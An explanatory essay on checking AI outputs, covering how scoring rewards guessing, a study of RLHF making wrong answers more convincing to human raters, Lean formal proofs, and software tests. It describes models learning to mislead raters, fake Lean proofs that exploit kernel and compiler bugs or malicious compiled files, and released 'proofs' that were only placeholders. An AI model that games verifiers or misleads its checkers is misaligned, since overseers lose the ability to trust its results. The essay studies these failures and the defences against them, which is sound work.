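# Verifying that AI outputs are correct, and what disclosed reasoning adds

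## What makes an AI output correct, and why wrong ones look right

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished model can produce a fluent answer on almost any subject, including subjects on which its training gave it nothing reliable. A reader who sees only the answer may not notice the difference between these answers and reliable ones.

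In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for an easily checked fact, the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, replied that Kalai had completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The university is right, but the dissertation dates from 2001 and is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The other two models placed it at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007, each with a different invented title.

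GPT-4o's answer contains no sign of the error. It is specific, and anyone in the field would find its title believable. An output is *correct* when it meets a standard that does not depend on how convincing it is: the statement is true, the proof is valid, or the program does what its specification requires. An output is *plausible* when a reader is likely to accept it because of how it looks and reads, which can be true of an incorrect output such as the invented title.

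A *checker* is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects an output. Measuring how good a checker is requires *ground truth*, the known right verdict on each output; for the dissertation, the title page supplies it. *False acceptance* is passing a wrong output, and *false rejection* is refusing a correct one. The two errors rarely do equal harm. Before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. A voter who distrusts a correct registration deadline spends a few minutes looking it up, but one who trusts a wrong deadline may be unable to vote.

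Many models now show the steps, evidence or considerations behind an answer along with the answer. This *disclosed reasoning* gives a checker more to inspect, but it comes from the same model and can be plausible and wrong in the same way as the answer.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is correct. A checker accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, so b is the false acceptance rate and 1 − a is the false rejection rate. Out of all the answers, a share ap is both correct and accepted, and a share b(1 − p) is both wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that is correct is therefore:

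ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Suppose 70% of answers are correct (p = 0.7), and the checker accepts 95% of correct answers (a = 0.95) and 40% of wrong ones (b = 0.4). Out of a thousand answers, it accepts 665 of the 700 correct ones and 120 of the 300 wrong ones. So 665 of the 785 accepted answers, or about 85%, are correct. That is a useful improvement on 70%, but roughly one accepted answer in seven is still wrong.

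Lowering b, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, would help more than raising a. If the checker accepted every correct answer (a = 1) but b stayed at 0.4, about 85% of the accepted answers would be correct. Cutting b to 0.1 while keeping a at its original value would bring that to about 96%. The quality of the incoming answers also matters. With the original checker and a weaker model that is right 30% of the time (p = 0.3), only half of the accepted answers would be correct.

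When a = b, the formula reduces to p. A checker that passes wrong answers as readily as correct ones gives the reader no information, whether it accepts 30% of all answers or 90%. The effect of a check depends only on the ratio of a to b, which multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. In the example, odds of 7 to 3 become about 5.5 to 1.

The value of b depends on both the checker and the wrong answers being checked. A proofreader who catches every garbled sentence has a low b when a model's errors are garbled and a high b when they read well. So it matters what kind of errors training a language model tends to produce.

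### Scoring that rewards a guess

Some false statements come from false statements in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce others even if every training document were accurate. Their proof turns the model into a checker. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. Build a test in which half the items come from real, valid text and half come at random from E, and let the model "accept" any text to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong texts. Then:

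model's error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to outputs above that threshold and the share of real text those outputs make up. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The term |V|/|E| is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates.

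The factor of two means that producing valid text is, in a statistical sense, harder than recognising it. It arises because wrong texts make up only half the test, so a wrong text above the threshold adds at least 1/|E| to the model's own error rate but only 1/(2|E|) to the test's. The argument for valid texts below the threshold depends on δ. If δ is small, the model places about as much probability below the threshold as real text does. The valid texts there are few and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest of that probability must fall on wrong texts.

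Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to tell good spelling from bad and makes few spelling errors. Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. For such arbitrary facts, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rule of thumb that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times in the data.

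Even so, a finished product can avoid confident falsehoods. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the ground truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample to claims that hallucination is inevitable. Their program looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It is consistent with Xu's result because it fails to answer most questions, but it never states a falsehood. This leaves the question of why developers' later training has not brought models closer to that behaviour.

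"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' guessing to the way they are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model with a probability q of being right scores q on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering therefore scores higher on average even when q is 1 in 365, just as guessing does for students on an exam without negative marking. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

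Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, quantify this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

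The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability q of being correct has an expected score of q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when q is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

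The same model can apparently be cautious or reckless depending on the scoring described in its instructions. When the instructions said that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should always make its best guess, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. But models don't always adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all finished with negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question.

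The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on those four models: generate two answers and abstain if they disagree. It cut errors, but it lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61) and raised every score under open rubrics. A developer who judges models by accuracy would therefore have reason to leave the safeguard out. This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about causes, because the experiment changed the prompts, not the training, and nobody trained the same model under two scoring rules to compare the results.

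### Training on human approval

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. No step requires anyone to establish whether an output is correct. The training signal is the raters' approval, which tracks correctness only as far as they can judge it.

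*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model fitted to their choices learns the same preference. Training can then raise approval by making more answers correct (raising p), as intended, or by making wrong answers more convincing (raising b).

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to measure the rise in b. They took small language models before and after RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from both, without saying which was which, on 250 questions for each of two tasks:

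- **Reading.** Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, with the passage in front of them, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ground truth came from panels of three to five people with no time limit.
- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a set problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. Ground truth came from an average of 34 prepared tests per problem.

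For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated human judgements on this kind of question and one that imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest prepared tests. This was a fair imitation of human raters, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot.

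Human approval rose in every setting while correctness barely moved. False acceptance, measured on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, rose sharply:

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

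The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. These are percentage points, and each is a relative increase of about 60%. The raters had not become less diligent, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests. But some wrong programs passed every test they wrote, and wrong answers in the reading task came with more coherent arguments.

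After training with the general reward, the model chose the right answer about half the time, and raters misjudged 48.2% of its answers. When p is one half, the acceptance formula gives an overall misjudgement rate of (1 − a + b)/2, so a and b must have been within about four percentage points of each other. The same rough calculation gives a gap of about 18 points before training. Training therefore made the raters' approval, already a weak sign of correctness, almost uninformative.

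It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF would do the same. While trying to build on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but never the passage, so it had no way to reward correctness. The language model received only the opening of each passage during training. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found that in 86 to 88% of cases the shortened passage did not contain enough to settle the question. Under those conditions, training could improve very little except persuasion.

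Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three settings, reading with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two settings.

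In a follow-up test, they put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy fell to near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text cannot be the whole explanation, and the choice of model or prompt must have played some part. An effect that disappears after modest changes is a poor guide to what happens in a commercial laboratory. Wen and colleagues defended the design to them by saying that real raters also lack time to check long texts. That is a fair point about raters, but the original paper had not mentioned the truncation.

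Much of the original study still holds. Its raters did accept those wrong answers, and the faulty training did not affect the figures from before RLHF, when careful people, paid extra for correct verdicts, accepted 30 to 47% of wrong outputs under a time limit. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates a pressure to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from their users' reactions. But the size of the effect on the reading task no longer holds as an estimate for standard RLHF. The programming result is less doubtful but still unconfirmed. Truncation affected about a third of its prompts, far fewer than in the reading task, and the experiment has not yet been rerun with the fault corrected.

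### Cheap and costly checking

Wen's raters did badly partly because they had three minutes to check an answer about a 5,000-token passage, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. To verify the answer properly, they would have had to do nearly all the work of answering the question themselves. Most of them could only skim the passage and then rely on the model's argument.

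The dissertation title is at the other extreme. Few people could produce it from memory, but anyone can confirm it from a library record in a minute. Similarly, finding the factors of a large number may take enormous effort, but multiplying them to check the answer takes almost none. For tasks like these, a reader can be strict about checking, and it hardly matters how persuasive the wrong answers are.

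Let D be the effort of doing a task oneself, C the effort of checking the model's attempt, and p the share of attempts that are correct. Assume for simplicity that the check is perfect. Every attempt must be checked, and the person must also redo the wrong ones, so the average effort per task is C + (1 − p)D. This is less than D only when C is less than pD. If 70% of attempts are correct, delegating and checking saves effort only if checking takes less than 70% of the effort of doing the task. When checking takes more than that, people either do the task themselves or, more often, check less than they should, and b rises.

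A single output can be easy to check in one respect and hard to check in another. A reader can confirm that each sentence in a summary is true by looking it up, but to confirm that the summary omits nothing important, they have to go through the original, which the summary was meant to save them from doing. Similarly, running a program on a few inputs is quick but can establish little, as Wen's raters showed with their two or three tests each. The gap between the time needed to find an answer and the time needed to check it is widest in mathematics, where a computer can verify in minutes a proof that took years to find, provided that someone has first written it in a form the computer can read.

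## Checking mathematics with formal proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it and filling in the steps the author skipped, but they can miss a wrong step that seems persuasive. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That check involves far too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians write the proof as code and use software called a *proof assistant* to check each step.

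Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. More than 700 people have contributed to its library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that can be used in new proofs.

### A small theorem in Lean

This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
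    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It names the theorem, introduces four natural numbers, and assumes that a is twice m (labelled `ha`) and that b is twice n (labelled `hb`). The conclusion is that a + b is twice the sum of m and n.

The last line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n. It then uses a library theorem, `Nat.mul_add`, to multiply out the right-hand side. The two sides are now identical, which completes the proof.

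Commands like `rw` are small programs that construct a much more detailed proof. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, then checks whether each step of that proof is valid. If a fault in `rw` produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel applies the same checks to a proof written by a language model, regardless of how well it reads. As long as the kernel is correct, its false acceptance rate is zero. False rejection is common, because the kernel also rejects sound arguments that the author has not spelled out in full.

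Every proof has to start somewhere. Besides the rules built into the kernel, ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal when each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one number.

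Authors can add their own axioms in Lean, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. They can also write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will give a warning but still compile the file. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether any part of the proof uses `sorry`.

Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. AI systems can now read a paper and write the Lean version themselves, a process mathematicians call *autoformalisation*, and they produce the code far faster than anyone can read it.

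### Four questions

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. Some readers assumed that every paper with Lean code had to be right. Others thought the code meant little, because Lean had recently had a bug in its kernel. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, took a position between the two in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code carries real information, he argued, but only once someone has answered four questions about it:

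1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard expected the OpenAI code to pass, but noted that for many of the papers nobody had yet run the tests.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check that the statement is the one the author meant. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

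That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, so the error will come out. A statement that is weaker than intended does more damage, because it can have a valid proof. Something close to this happened in the OpenAI release. According to the Xena Project post, about 290 theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved every paper's main theorem, but it published the code alongside the papers, and a reader who saw "Lean" next to a title could easily assume that it did.

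Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported on 8 October that 162 of the 722 papers in the release had a Lean check. Five weeks later, Buzzard wrote in a post that around 45% of them, or roughly 325, had some Lean code. The two figures may measure different things, and OpenAI had said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that more formalisations would follow. OpenAI has retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

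A Lean expert can compare a short statement with its informal version in a minute or two, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

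Proving the theorem gives some evidence that its definitions are correct. If a definition described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But this only helps detect mistakes that make the theorem false. If a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still provable.

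Similar problems affect the benchmarks for theorem-proving models. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 published proofs from two such models, all of which passed the kernel check. But when they used an automatic similarity score to compare the formal statements with the original problems, they found a mismatch in 15.2% of cases for one model on one benchmark. A similarity score is a crude way to judge mathematical meaning, but this figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found by hand.

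### Does the code compile?

Large proofs are difficult even to compile, which should be the easy part. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could say nothing about the result until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

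Code can also stop compiling as Lean changes. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes how the site's owners applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind their pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two of the files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. (Thirteen statements on the pages also went beyond what the files proved, which fails the first question.) So a claim that a proof compiles is meaningful only if the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib are given.

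### Does it prove the theorem as stated?

A file can state the right theorem and compile without proving it. Yang and colleagues found that the "released proofs" from a third model, Goedel-Prover-V2, for one benchmark were only the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of proofs.

Extra axioms are harder to notice. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem. They use the command `native_decide`, which settles a question by running compiled code instead of working through it in the kernel. For one obscure operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's logical definition. Together, the two answers produced a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The kernel worked correctly, and `#print axioms` reveals the problem by listing an additional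 axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler.

This command has honest uses too. In the ProofGate audit, 11 of the 197 proofs from one model, Kimina-Prover, relied on it. Those proofs may well be right, but a reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

An author could also change a definition, so that a theorem with the familiar wording says something trivial. The Lean developers built a tool, Comparator, to catch substitutions like these. The person doing the checking writes a *challenge* file containing the statement, with `sorry` for a proof. The submitter supplies a *solution* file containing the same statement and an actual proof. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works in five steps:

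1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change on the computer.
2. It exports both results in a plain format, again in a sandbox.
3. It checks that every definition used in the statement is identical in the two exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on an approved list.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and through a second kernel if the user wants one.

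The sandbox is necessary because building a Lean file can run programs contained in the file. A malicious file could delete the user's data or quietly alter the challenge. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that planted a corrupted number in Lean's memory. Two other checking tools loaded the compiled file directly and accepted the proof. Comparator exported the file as text first, which turned the corrupted number into an ordinary one, and the proof no longer worked. In the discussion that followed, Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, explained that the tool should treat both the submitted file and its compiled version as malicious input.

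Comparator still depends on the challenge file and everything it imports being trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the submission beforehand, since that could have tampered with the challenge. The sandbox, operating system and hardware must also work properly, and at least one of the kernels must be correct.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the submitter to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement S, meant to be either "true" or "false", along with a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when S does. A submitter could define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, on every answer that fills in a definition.

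### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

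de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the error to the way the kernel handled certain nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are themselves a list of trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary version. Some parameters disappeared in the process, and the kernel never checked them. A meaningless expression in one of those places was enough to prove a contradiction. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

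Nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but the Collatz test used an old version of nanoda with an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the report on Lean's kernel. The false proof passed both checkers because the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected happened to be one that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

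The case is a warning against simply multiplying the error rates of separate checks. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, only one in a million randomly chosen false proofs would pass both. But someone who wants to cheat, or a model that keeps trying until something passes, is searching for a false proof that both kernels accept, so that estimate doesn't apply.

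Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He argued that Lean's kernel does too much and that independent checking had yet to prove its worth. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI, using an AI specialised in security, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers Paulson only in part, because experts had gone looking for these bugs and no one had submitted a false proof that used them. The results do suggest that the Collatz case, which needed two separate bugs, was unusual.

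Lean's developers have since tried to remove this kind of bug altogether. In October they added a kernel called con-leche, along with a proof that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have faults. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so confidence in con-leche still depends partly on the older kernel.

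Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to. The danger of an AI cheating this way on its own is therefore mostly theoretical for now. But AI systems are good at finding these bugs, and a developer who rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof gives it an incentive to exploit them.

### A valid formal proof of a different argument

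All four questions are about the theorem and its Lean code. A paper also contains a written argument, and a reader may assume that the Lean check covers that too.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time when a suitable external force acts on the fluid. It published a written proof and a Lean version. The theorem is correct, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the two proofs differ.

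The researchers first illustrate the problem with school algebra. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a deliberately wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

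In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. For a later estimate involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and the m + 4 lemma looks sound. Its proof relies on a sum over a two-dimensional grid whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, fast enough for the total to be finite. But anyone who uses the m + 4 lemma elsewhere cannot cite the Lean check as support for it.

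The mismatch follows from how autoformalisation works. The AI drafts a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written proof, and if that proof contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to compare the translation with the original.

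Navier–Stokes does not seem to be an isolated case. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report that many of the papers in OpenAI's October release also differ from their paired Lean files, some significantly. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any others. That seems right for the written arguments and intermediate results, but for the main theorem, a Lean proof that passes all four tests is better evidence than a referee's report.

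### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann proof of November 2026 avoided this problem because it had no written version that the Lean could differ from. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had made with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

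The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It holds that wherever this function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, the real part of the input is 1/2. Mathlib already defined this statement, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's definition. Mathlib's definition writes the negative even integers as −2(n + 1) because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, the same detail that made the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem wrong. It also excludes the input 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value.

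Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the code the same day, using Claude Code to run the tests. By that evening, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, could report that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies, so nobody had altered a definition. Four kernels had also given their verdicts:

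| Kernel | Relation to Lean's official kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | The official kernel, run separately | Accepted every module |
| nanoda | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Independent, with a proof of consistency | Accepted the full proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Closely follows the official kernel | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a time limit |

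Lean4lean's acceptance adds less than nanoda's or con-leche's because lean4lean had contained the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case. Comparator was still running, and the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one of the data types in the proof. Con-leche's acceptance came from a newer version that Sutherland used.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, so nobody has to take Sutherland's or Claude's word for the result. Comparator and con-leche's comparison tool confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted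 the proof, using an export that malicious code in the original files could not reach.

Another proof of the same hypothesis appeared on 20 November, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of various AI models.

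AI can greatly speed up the checking of a written proof, at least when the proof contains an error. A reader who learns where a suspected error is can go to that page and judge it. But eight hours without a complaint would have shown very little, since the models might have missed a mistake on page 600. Alpöge's proof is many times longer, yet within a day nobody had a serious reason to doubt it.

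### True, but why?

No one yet understands Alpöge's proof as a whole. A certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want a proof to show them why and to give them ideas they can use on other problems.

They disagree about how much this matters. Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science and civilisation, and formal proof contributes directly to both. Buzzard and his co-authors put understanding first. Avigad and colleagues say that a formal proof "is not worth much if nobody uses it", and they doubt that Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem will have much lasting value. They also describe a sphere-packing team that tried to tidy up AI-written Lean code for its theorem and found it easier to start again.

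Part of this disagreement depends on the theorem. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic formalised it, so mathematicians learned little from the certificate. Avigad and colleagues accept that Navier–Stokes was different. Its written proof was mostly incomprehensible, and the Lean code is the main reason for believing the result. The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case, because without the certificate there would be almost no basis for believing it.

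In Torres's summary, Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations came first, a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes came second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand, because he knows of no stronger check than a Lean certificate, but he expected extracting its ideas to take years.

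The certificate should make that work easier. Every intermediate result in the 17 million lines has passed the same checks as the main theorem, so mathematicians can study one part without worrying that another is wrong. Some users of formal proof don't need the explanation. For example, an engineer with a proof that a program meets its specification mainly needs to know that the proof is valid and that the specification is the right one.

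## Checking software with tests and specifications

Few programs come with a proof of correctness. Programmers usually test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the answers they expect. A passing test shows that the program behaved correctly on that input. The tester has to guess whether it will also behave correctly on other inputs, and how reliable that guess is depends on which inputs they tried.

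Suppose a function called `pack` shortens text by replacing each run of a repeated letter with the letter and a count, so that "aaab" becomes "a3b1". A programmer asks a model for a function that restores the original text and gets this Python code:

```
def unpack(code):
    letters, counts = code[0::2], code[1::2]
    return "".join(x * int(n) for x, n in zip(letters, counts))
```

The second line separates alternate characters, so "a3b1" splits into the letters "ab" and the counts "31". The third line repeats each letter as many times as its count and joins the results. The programmer tries three inputs. "a3b1" gives "aaab", "c9" gives nine c's, and an empty text gives an empty text, all as expected.

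The function wrongly assumes that every count has one digit. Twelve a's shorten to "a12", but `unpack("a12")` returns a single "a" without an error message.

### Testing with many inputs

In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs in search of a counterexample. The obvious property here is that packing and then unpacking any text returns the original. Any text with ten or more of the same letter in a row breaks this property. Most such tools simplify the failing input, so the programmer would probably see just ten a's in a row.

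The tool still has to generate a suitable text. If it picks each letter at random from the whole alphabet, only about one 100-letter text in 60 billion will contain a run of ten. If it uses just two letters, about one in twelve will. So depending on how the tool generates its inputs, a thousand random tests could find the bug almost at once or have practically no chance of finding it.

Another method is to compare the new program with a *reference program*, a trusted program that already does the same job. It might be an older version, or a simple one that is too slow for everyday use. The tester runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs, so nobody has to work out the expected answers or think of a property to check. But the comparison cannot reveal an error that the two programs share.

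### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Many coding benchmarks use only tests to decide whether a model has succeeded. SWE-bench, one of the best known, takes its tasks from problems that people reported and later fixed in open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests for each task, and a model's change has to pass both. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the human fix is in place. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, and it checks whether the model's change has broken something else.

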